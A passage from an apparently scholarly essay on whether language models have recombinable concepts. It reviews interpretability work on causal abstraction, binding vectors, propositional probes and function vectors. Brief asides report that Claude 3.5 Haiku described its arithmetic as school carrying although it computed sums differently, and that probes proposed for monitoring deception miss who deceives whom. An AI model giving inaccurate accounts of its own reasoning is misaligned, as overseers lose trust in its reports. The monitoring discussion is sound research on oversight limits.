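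Both sides would therefore reject this direction, though for different reasons. Swapping one direction did more than swapping everything, which is a safer sign of trouble than the disputed correction. We should also check whether the altered activations resemble any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, push activations outside their natural range even when the swaps have the predicted effects. The grid makes this easy to check, because we can also give the model "Sally is a pilot". If the swap really replaced Sally's occupation, the altered activation should resemble the one for that sentence.

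### When any mapping is allowed

Geiger and colleagues had to rotate the activations before they could find the parts of their algorithm. A rotation is a simple way to translate activations into parts, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, we can match any network to any algorithm. Their proof rests on five assumptions:

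- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is with pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption limits the result to networks and algorithms that give the same answers, but those are exactly the cases that we need internal evidence to tell apart. Roughly, the proof relies on different inputs producing different activations. A mapping can therefore identify the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

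In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used language models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John. A complex mapping still made every swap succeed. Such a mapping also worked for small trained models that had never learned the task.

This is the same triviality that arose for text, where a creature could meet the constraint automatically if its own abilities determined what counted as a sentence. Here, the mapping determines what counts as Sally's part of an activation. The list-like system has a random list of numbers for each cell. A mapping could take the list for Sally the vet, look up its name and occupation, replace "vet" with "pilot", and return the list for Sally the pilot. All 1,600 swaps would succeed even though the system has no shared parts, because the mapping contains a copy of the grid.

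### Restricting the mapping

One response is to require that each part of the algorithm have its own place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under interventions without our knowing where the network represents each part. It uses a stricter definition that assigns each part a separate block of variables. This helps if we choose the variables beforehand, but not if the mapping can create them, as the mappings in the proof do.

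We could also allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which blocks the general proof. Some evidence supports this restriction. When Sutter and colleagues followed a model through training, complex mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while linear ones matched it better as the model improved. They admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Some networks also store information in ways that no linear mapping can separate, so we could miss real parts with this restriction.

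Linear mappings can also find parts that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a hypothesis that nobody believes, that a model uses the gender of a subject to choose between singular and plural verbs, writing "the man is" but "the woman are". Their mapping was a rotation plus a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates. In sentences not used to find the mapping, the swaps strongly shifted the model's verb choice in the predicted direction. One direction in the activations separates men from women, another pushes the model toward plural verbs, and the mapping had connected the two.

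A second case is more worrying, because the hypothesis was plausible. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one to get 91, and without the carry we would get 81. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of mapping to find two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to store the carry, and swapping it changed the answers as predicted. But when they erased those dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent normally. This strongly suggests that the model wasn't using those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a loss.

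Another restriction is to require that the mapping generalize. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their complex mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, most swaps failed. Geiger and colleagues think generalization is the right place to look for an answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, but deny that every such claim explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training. They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which parts of a model located with linear mappings helped predict how it would handle new versions of a task.

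This requirement follows from Evans's constraint, and we would need it even without the theorem. The constraint covers combinations that a thinker may never have met, so a mapping that works only for the cells used to find it provides no evidence that the model meets the constraint. The test cells in the grid apply this requirement, and they would expose a mapping that merely stored half the table.

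They wouldn't expose a link like the one between gender and verbs. Suppose one direction separates sentences about vets from sentences about pilots but the model never uses it, and another direction makes the model write about planes. A mapping that connects the two could work for every name in the grid, including in cells left out of the search. The model would have a reusable way of writing about planes but wouldn't use it when it reads that Sally is a pilot.

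We can check for such false links in several ways. First, erasing the located part should make the model worse at questions about people's occupations. Second, the activations should lie in the right region before any swap. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted a real feature for singular and plural subjects, the sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that leads to singular verbs. With the false feature for gender, the sentences about men and women all lay in the singular region, and only a swap moved any of them out of it. Third, we can locate the occupation with one kind of question and test it with another. If we found the part by asking what Sally works with, swapping it should also change what the model says about her training, her uniform and whether she needs a license. Swapping a direction that only makes the model mention planes is unlikely to change all of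 those answers correctly.

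## Evidence from how models attach properties to individuals

To distinguish "Sally is tall and Mary is short" from "Sally is short and Mary is tall", a model needs more than reusable states for Sally, Mary, *tall* and *short*. It also has to bind each property to the right person, and to do so in a general way. A model that had to learn separately how to attach *short* to Sally and how to attach it to Mary would be list-like, even if its states for Sally, Mary and *short* were reusable.

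### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages, saying for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. Most of their experiments used LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model. They proposed that the model answers by tagging the words:

1. When it reads "Alice", it adds a list of numbers to the activation there, which marks Alice as belonging to the first pair.
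2. When it reads "France", it adds a matching list that marks France as belonging to the first pair too.
3. It marks "Bob" and "Thailand" as the second pair in the same way.
4. When the question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

The added lists are called binding vectors. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the tags for names and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the tags for countries, the four activations are

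$$f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad g(\text{France}) + c_1 \qquad f(\text{Bob}) + b_2 \qquad g(\text{Thailand}) + c_2$$

$f(\text{Alice})$ depends only on the name, and $b_1$ depends only on the pair. Smolensky's tensor products bind by multiplication, but addition is enough here because each word keeps its own position and the sums stay separate.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second passage with different people and countries, then replaced the activations for "France" with those for the second passage's first country. The model now gave the new country's capital as Alice's city, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. They replaced the activations at every layer and left those of later words alone, so the model could not recompute the country's state from the new context. If that state had fused the country with the person in the second passage, the model should have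 failed when asked about Alice. Replacing a name also worked, but that is less informative because the model reads "Alice" before "France", so its state for Alice can't contain anything about France.

They also swapped the tags and left everything else in place. Averaging the difference between the second name's activation and the first's over many passages removes the dependence on particular names and leaves $b_2 - b_1$. Adding this to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original passage.

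| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

If the exchange had merely damaged the activations, the model would have guessed, and about half of its answers would have matched the original passage. Scores near zero mean that it systematically gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, since Alice and France then share the second tag. Random lists of the same size had almost no effect. (The scores correct for a tendency to favor whichever country comes later, whoever the question is about.)

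### How widely the same tags work

One averaged difference changed the pairing for many names and countries, which would be hard to explain if the model had a separate routine for each combination. Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether tags from one kind of sentence work in another. They erased the tags in passages about three people and where they live, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 percent). Then they added tags they had measured elsewhere.

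| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same kind of passage | 88% |
| "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" | 87% |
| Foods that people like | 80% |
| Colored shapes | 71% |
| Random lists | 31% |

The sentence with "respectively" matters because a rule that copies the nearest name would get it wrong. The result for shapes suggests that the model attaches a color to a square much as it attaches a country to Alice.

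The model also draws inferences from the altered pairs, so the tags affect more than which word it copies from the passage. In a harder task, the passage said that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model had to say what color Elizabeth likes. LLaMA 65B correctly answered 73 percent of questions about the first person and 79 percent of those about the second. Exchanging one set of tags reduced these scores to between 24 and 28 percent, and exchanging both sets brought them back to 71 and 77 percent.

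But Feng and Steinhardt found a task in which a model doesn't use tags. They asked a related model, Tulu 13B, to classify film reviews with a key such as "C: Negative, A: Positive". If the model used tags, its state for "Negative" would contain the word and a tag for the first line, and swapping the letters wouldn't change it. Yet copying only the states for the end of "Negative" and the space after it from a key with the letters swapped was almost enough to reverse the model's answers. The model had combined the letter and the option in a single state. It could still build such states with a general rule for joining any letter to any option, so this doesn't make it list-like. But we can't assume that a model uses the same method of binding for every format.

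The method is also harder to test when a property takes more than one word to express. In one task, the model had to infer people's occupations from sentence-long biographies. Replacing the activations for a name still worked, but replacing those for a biography's first token didn't move the occupation, presumably because the information was spread over its later tokens. Tags from this task raised accuracy in the passages about cities to only 47 percent.

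### Reading whole propositions

An ordinary probe can detect that a model is representing a cat, but not that it is representing the cat as sitting on the mat. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how binding helps researchers detect the whole proposition. They can probe for the concepts first and then work out which ones the model binds together.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a system for Tulu 2 13B in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Four probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods, and a separate measure compares the tags in two activations. For each country, occupation or food, the system picks the name whose tag matches best and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

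To find where the tags are, they took passages about two people and moved both tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could no longer match countries to people. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, that together restored the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to exchange tags between any two of three people, although the search had used passages with only two. Distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that produce the predicted swaps, did worse. Its directions exchanged the tags of the first and second people but not those of the second and third.

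Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each text gave three facts about each of two people.

| | Template | Story | Spanish story |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts right, from the probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| All six facts right, from asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |

The scores for the harder texts understate the probes' accuracy, because one wrong fact in six counts as a failure. With partial credit, the probes scored 90 percent on the stories and 78 percent on the Spanish versions, compared with about a third when random dimensions replaced those for the tags. Some of the errors also had nothing to do with binding, since the food probe found the right foods in Spanish only 58 percent of the time.

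When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, the model's answers gave all six facts only 7 percent of the time, while the probes still recovered them 98 percent of the time. The model's activations kept the right pairs even though its answers were wrong, so tests that rely only on output would have underestimated the model.

The probes can detect only a few kinds of proposition. They assign the relation based on the kind of word, so they would output that Carol lives in Italy even if the text said she had fled it. With three people, the matching measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, though swapping their tags worked. The names and countries come from separate lists, so a name and a country can't swap places the way the two nouns can in "the octopus ate the fish", an example from Vegner and colleagues. Feng and colleagues left this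 kind of binding, between individuals and their roles, to future work.

### Exchanging subject and object

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied roles in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3.6-27B. Across the study's sentences, either of two people could be, for example, the one who treats the other. Word order and construction also varied, so that a probe could not rely on which person was mentioned first. Probes could identify each person's role from the full activations almost perfectly, even for pairs of people absent from the probes' training data.

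The study focused mainly on a small part of the activations that researchers can translate into words, and that others had proposed monitoring for signs of deception. Probes limited to this part did little better than chance at identifying who had which role, so the models must keep most of that information elsewhere. A monitor that read only this part might detect *model*, *user* and *deceive*, but not who was planning to deceive whom.

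This is weaker evidence than Feng and Steinhardt had for countries. Dawlah and colleagues tried to push the models' representations of people toward one role or the other, and the pushes affected binding no more than control pushes did. The models' activations contain general information about roles, but these experiments did not find a change that makes a model swap the roles.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry that a network might have unrelated states for John as lover and John as loved. It builds a probe for subjects and another for objects from a single set of word representations. These probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately for each position. This suggests that the activations represent a noun in related ways in both roles, though, like any probing result, it doesn't show that the model uses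 this relationship.

### Learning to follow a chain of variables

All these models had finished their training, so the experiments couldn't show how binding develops or which combinations the models had already met. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each had sixteen assignments and a question. A shorter example is:

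```
b = 8
k = 2
q = b
j = k
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z gets its value from q, which gets it from b. The lines about k and j are distractors. In training, the answer was between one and four steps away.

The model went through three stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 percent right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent when it started giving the number on the first or second line, which is often correct because long chains tend to begin there. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 percent. Six training runs with different random seeds all followed this pattern.

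To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and transplanted activations from the altered program. In the example, the 8 would move from the first line to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the model used at least some of the same components for both. The researchers also located separate parts of the activations for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers had the intended effect 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for names. In chains of four steps, they could trace the signal only partway, so their account of the longest chains is incomplete.

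The researchers took several precautions against shortcuts. Each program usually contained several long chains, so the model couldn't just pick the longest. In one experiment, they left out of training a random tenth of the 260 possible pairings of a variable (one of 26 letters) with a number (one of ten digits). The resulting model did about as well as one trained on all 260. It could also follow chains of up to thirteen steps and handle programs of between two and 25 lines, provided the answer wasn't near the beginning.

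When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The model had kept its early shortcut and added the general method on top of it. This drop was not visible in the model's score of 99.9 percent on ordinary test programs. A large language model might therefore also bind in a general way in most cases and rely on local rules in others.

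Fodor complained that nothing about networks guarantees that they will recombine their parts. This experiment partly bears him out. In earlier trials with simpler programs, Wu and colleagues found that models could succeed without learning to bind variables at all. With the right data, however, a standard transformer learned to do it every time, without any special component for the purpose. (The letters in these programs don't stand for anyone, of course, so this is evidence about the machinery of binding and not about concepts.)

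### Twenty pairs instead of two

Feng and Steinhardt's passages had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models, with between 2 and 72 billion weights, on lists of up to twenty. They wanted to know what a model uses to find the right item, and designed pairs of texts in which each possible method leads to a different answer. In this example, each text lists what four people love and ends with a question about one of them:

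| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They took the activation at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the model's run on the first text.

| What the activation carries over | Answer to the first text |
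|---|---|
| The position of the pair: second | jam |
| The person asked about: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the item itself: pie | pie |
| None of these | tea |

Models used all three. With twenty pairs, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in a small Gemma model. Many other answers came from nearby pairs, as though the ninth pair's tag were hard to tell from the eighth's or tenth's. The name and the pointer were more precise and helped the model find the right item where position was unreliable.

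A pointer to the answer is easy to confuse with the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested which one the activation held. They changed the second text to say that Ann loves cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The transplanted activation no longer made the model answer "cod". Transplanting the activation one layer later did, because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

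They then wrote a formula that combines a broad peak around the pair's position with two sharp peaks for the name and the pointer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions of the small Gemma model's answers scored 0.95. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all twenty pairs as equally likely, which scored 0.50.

A pair's place in a list is different from a word's place in the text. The order of the pairs can therefore matter a lot, even though Feng and Steinhardt found that changing the apparent positions of words barely affected the pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that models encode the order of the pairs in a small part of the activations, and that changing this information changes which properties the model attaches to which individuals. A model that has already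 marked Bob as second can keep treating him as second when researchers change the apparent position of his name.

Distance weakens binding too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the pairs. The model relied less on names as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

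Evans's constraint concerns a different kind of limit. A list-like system would fail on particular combinations, such as Pete and pie, wherever they appeared, whereas these models have trouble with whatever is in the middle of a long list. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concepts in the middle.

### Several relations, and things that change

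*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence comes from very short texts with few pairs, and usually one relation for each individual. If Carol was born in Peru and works in Italy, marking all three words as belonging together doesn't show which country she was born in and which she works in. The study finds that models organize this information like a grid, with a cell for each combination of an individual and a relation. Carol's birthplace would have one cell and her workplace another, and the model can retrieve the country from either. Unlike an entry in a list-like system, such a cell works like an address that can hold any country.

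Properties can also change as a text goes on. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small group of attention heads in both Gemma and Llama models that passes along updated pairs and uses them when the model is asked a question. The two families differ somewhat in where the information appears in the attention calculation.

But models don't seem to keep a full record of the situation in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B for such a record after it read about objects moving between boxes. At the final word, the probes could not consistently recover which objects were where. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their small transformer, where the best probe for the values of all the variables got only 31 percent of them right. These models apparently leave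 the information spread over the text and look up what they need. That is compatible with the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to think each thought, but not to think them all at once.

These experiments are good evidence that large models can attach almost any short property to almost any name, including combinations they are unlikely to have seen. There is less evidence for long descriptions and for exchanging roles. How reliably the method works also depends on the format and the length of the list.

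### Binding in a prompt and concepts in the weights

The tags exist only in the activations, so the model has no record that Alice lives in France unless the text stays in the prompt. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is stored in the model's weights. A model can handle these two kinds of information very differently. For example, the reversal curse affects facts a model learned in training far more than facts in its prompt.

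A model only needs to distinguish Alice from Bob to tag her. It needs no information about her, so the same method could work for a newly invented name. Evans's constraint is about the concepts a thinker already has. If a model has a concept of Marie Curie, it should be able to combine that concept with *living in Bangkok*, not just attach Bangkok to the words "Marie Curie".

When Feng and Steinhardt moved the representation of a country to a different person, the model still gave the country's capital, which the passage never mentioned. The representation therefore gave the model access to what it had learned about that country in training. Alice and Bob are only names, so the experiments don't show whether the same is true of representations of individuals. We could test this with passages about Marie Curie and Napoleon by exchanging their tags and asking where the chemist lives. To answer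 correctly, the model would have to combine its stored knowledge of Curie with a property it had only just attached to her.

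## Evidence from swapping concepts and operations inside a model

To combine *Marie Curie* with *living in Bangkok*, a model needs tags that mark them as a pair, a state for each, and operations that work whatever concepts those states represent. Researchers look for the states and operations by copying the state for a concept or an operation from one prompt into another and checking whether the output changes as it should.

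### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used separate English, French and Chinese prompts to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small". Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model might have handled the three prompts separately, or it might have used a single procedure with separate parts for the operation, the adjective and the language.

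A single unit in a language model tends to have many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's units using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something people can name, such as smallness, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Because the imitation is imperfect, they used the second network only to identify which features mattered, then made the swaps in Haiku itself.

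| Part | What replaced it | Where | What the model then gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | *Synonym* for *opposite* | Last word position, middle layers | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Adjective | *Hot* for *small* | The word for "small", early layers | An opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Another language | Last word position, first few layers | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

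The features for *synonym* and *hot* came from English prompts, yet they worked in the French and Chinese prompts and produced answers in those languages. If the system were list-like, there would be no reason to expect part of an English entry to work in a Chinese one. Replacing *small* with *hot* also wasn't equivalent to editing the text, since the model didn't respond as if an English word had appeared in a French sentence.

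Two operations, two adjectives and three languages make twelve combinations. The original prompts cover three of them, and swapping the operation or the adjective produced six more. The researchers changed only one part at a time, so they didn't test the last three, synonyms of "hot", which would have required two swaps. The combinations were also familiar, because any large body of text mentions the opposite of "hot". The experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku shares parts among a few ordinary combinations, but it doesn't test how far the sharing extends.

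Changing the operation also required a strong intervention. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal level, which is the level they reach when a prompt asks for a synonym. The swap began to work at about four times the normal level, with little difference between languages. If these features were the model's whole state for *synonym*, their normal level should have been enough. They may be only part of that state, or other parts of the model may still have represented the request for an opposite. But if the intervention had merely damaged the activations, it would have been unlikely to produce suitable synonyms in three languages.

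Even these three prompts didn't share every feature. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the procedure, 20 were active for all three prompts, and only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. The step that leads from *small* and *opposite* to *large* seems to depend on attention, which the method doesn't explain. The researchers chose this case because their method worked on it. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

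One feature in Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model therefore uses the same step for explicit sums and for journal dates, where the addition is implicit.

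### Extracting a task and adding it to another

The features for *opposite* and *synonym* resemble something that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had found in older models. If a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "clean:", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", even though nobody has mentioned opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the state that carries the task from the examples to the answer:

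1. Run the model on many lists of examples of one task and average each attention head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show any task. Run the model again, replacing one head's output with its average from the first step.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Repeat for every head and for many tasks.
4. Add together the averages for the heads that helped most. The sum is the function vector for the task.

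In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten of the 448 heads were enough. The researchers then added the vector to the activation at the end of a prompt that contained no examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and the much larger Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. Without the vector, GPT-J never completed "When I think of *x*, I usually" with the opposite of *x*, but with it, the model did so 61 percent of the time.

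Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for new tasks by addition. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. If each vector has one part for which item to use and another for what to do with it, then

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

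should make the model answer "Paris". This is the same prediction that the linear representation hypothesis makes about four neighboring cells of Evans's grid. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on eight tasks, each applied to the last item of a list.

| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector measured directly | Vector built by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
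| Capitalize it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's maker | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give its opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Vectors built by addition did at least as well as directly measured ones on seven of the eight tasks, and on three they did better than giving the model ten examples. The low scores have different causes. GPT-J can form plurals from lists when it has examples, but neither kind of vector gets it to do so reliably, so both must leave out much of what the model uses, and addition isn't the cause. Translation is the only task where the built vector did clearly worse than the measured one. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition may work when choosing an item and transforming it depend on separate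 mechanisms, which would explain why it works better on some tasks than others.

### The same concept in another format

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors in two Llama 3.1 models depended heavily on the question's format, although a vector for opposites should work just as well in multiple-choice questions as in open ones. The vector for opposites in multiple-choice questions was more similar to the vector for naming a category in multiple-choice questions than to the vector for opposites in open questions.

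They therefore looked for attention heads in a different way. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same concept were more alike than pairs with different concepts. A few heads did well on this test, and the researchers added up the outputs of the best three to get what they call a concept vector. For a given concept, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means they point the same way. Sometimes the right concept was present even though the model gave a wrong answer.

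The method found nothing comparable for *next* and *previous*. No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, compared with as much as 0.75 for opposites and the other verbal ones. The larger model could still say what comes next in a familiar list, such as the days of the week, and got 98 percent of such questions right. But it had trouble with puzzles about rearranged alphabets. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ghi" should become "ghj" in the normal alphabet, but the answer may be different in a scrambled one. The model solved 35 percent of these puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10 percent after a slight rearrangement, and none with the most scrambled alphabets. Its ability to say what comes next seems to be tied to the lists it knows. (A nonlinear state for *next* could have escaped the researchers' method, as they point out.)

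*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the comparison to seven concepts and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular in different formats. The two kinds of vectors also came from mostly different heads. In each model, the twenty best heads for each kind had at most four in common.

In one example, the prompt mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French, and ended with "salty". Without any change, Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent. The researchers then added vectors for *opposite* taken from three kinds of prompts.

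| Source of the vector | Main effect of the function vector | Main effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" up 31 and 27 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The concept vector looks much more like a reusable part, but it strengthens a task that the prompt already suggests and can hardly start one. When the researchers added vectors to prompts without examples in the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B gave a word's opposite 58 percent of the time with the function vector and 2 percent with the concept vector. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind the concept vector may recognize the task and pass it to other heads that carry it out, or may be a backup that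 the model normally doesn't need. The concept vector would help produce ordinary answers only if the first explanation is right.

This partly conflicts with the experiment on Haiku, where features for *synonym* from an English prompt gave French and Chinese answers. The difference may come from the methods. A function vector sums everything that certain heads output, so it can include the language and the format along with the task. Lindsey and colleagues picked out features for the operation, dealt with language separately, and used the same sentence form in every language. Moving their synonym features into a multiple-choice question would show whether Haiku's representation of the operation is more general than the function vectors in Llama and Qwen.

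### When directions interfere

Two directions that each work alone may not work together. Suppose two directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. If we add both to an activation, each concept gets a push of

$$1 + c$$

because the second direction partly points along the first or against it. *ORBIT* (2026) measured such angles for styles of writing. The cosine between *concise* and *expert* was −0.45, so adding the two would give each only 55 percent of the intended push. For *casual* and *empathetic* it was 0.46, which would give each 146 percent. This kind of interference is predictable, and we could correct for it by rescaling the vectors, as long as the model's response is proportional to the push. But the sizes of the vectors also varied a lot from layer to layer, so one trait can swamp another.

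Logical combinations depend on these angles too. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept by a matrix that marks out the concept's directions, and defines AND, OR and NOT on these matrices. AND keeps only the directions that both concepts share. If two concepts share almost no directions, AND leaves hardly anything, whereas OR and NOT work well. This is a problem for combining independent concepts, since a person can be both tall and a vet even if the states for *tall* and *vet* don't overlap.

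A direction can also be less specific than its name suggests. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) tested vectors for mathematical concepts in two models. On prompts that weren't about any of the concepts, adding a vector shifted the larger model's text toward the right concept in 48 of 53 cases. The paper also tested texts about a narrower concept, adding the vector for the broader concept it falls under. These texts were already full of related ideas. The broader concept moved more than its relatives did on average, but its median rank among 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th, so many others moved further.

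*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured a vector for each of 36 combinations of six colors and six shapes in models that process images. Swapping one vector for another counted as a success only if the model reported the new object and no longer reported the old one. Swaps using vectors made by averaging activations succeeded 78 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 75 percent in a Gemma model, while swaps using directions from ordinary probes succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. The study takes this as a sign that the models build such objects by addition. But because it measured a vector for every combination, the swaps could succeed even if a model had 36 unrelated states. It would be more informative to build the vector for a red square from the vectors for red circles, blue squares and blue circles, as Todd and colleagues did with tasks.

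### What a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge leaves open

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features give language models a basic form of conceptual understanding. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, activates most strongly only for that bridge, and affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a model understands a concept when it connects different appearances of the same thing in this way.

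That is a substantial achievement, but it concerns only one row label in Evans's grid and doesn't show whether the model can fill the cells. When Anthropic turned the feature up very high, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature added the bridge to unrelated topics, but did not substitute it for another thing while leaving the rest of the thought unchanged. To show recombination, we would have to replace, for example, the model's representation of the Brooklyn Bridge with that of the Golden Gate Bridge in a story about a painter, and find that the model now said the painter worked in San Francisco and needed orange paint.

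Beckmann and Queloz place two levels of understanding above conceptual understanding, so they don't claim that features alone are enough for all understanding. The lower of the two is knowledge of how things are, which connects features into facts, and the higher is a grasp of principles that unify many facts. They add that what they call parallel mechanisms complicate all three levels. A language model often reaches an answer by several routes at once, many of them narrow and unreliable by themselves. For example, when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words about sport raise the probability of several sports, while the name separately raises the probability of basketball.

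Addition works this way too. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5, then combines these to get 95. (When asked how it did the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.) The second route relies on something like a memorized table of last digits. If $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 99, the entry for 6 and 9, in either order, applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums. The model may therefore use a memorized list for digits and still recombine numbers.

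Other mechanisms apply only in particular cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could recover the state of the whole board from its activations, and changing that state in the activations changed the moves it made. But it also appears to use many rules for particular squares, such as one that applies only when someone has just played on A4. If the network needs a separate version of that rule for each square, it isn't using one operation for all of them, even if it represents the whole board.

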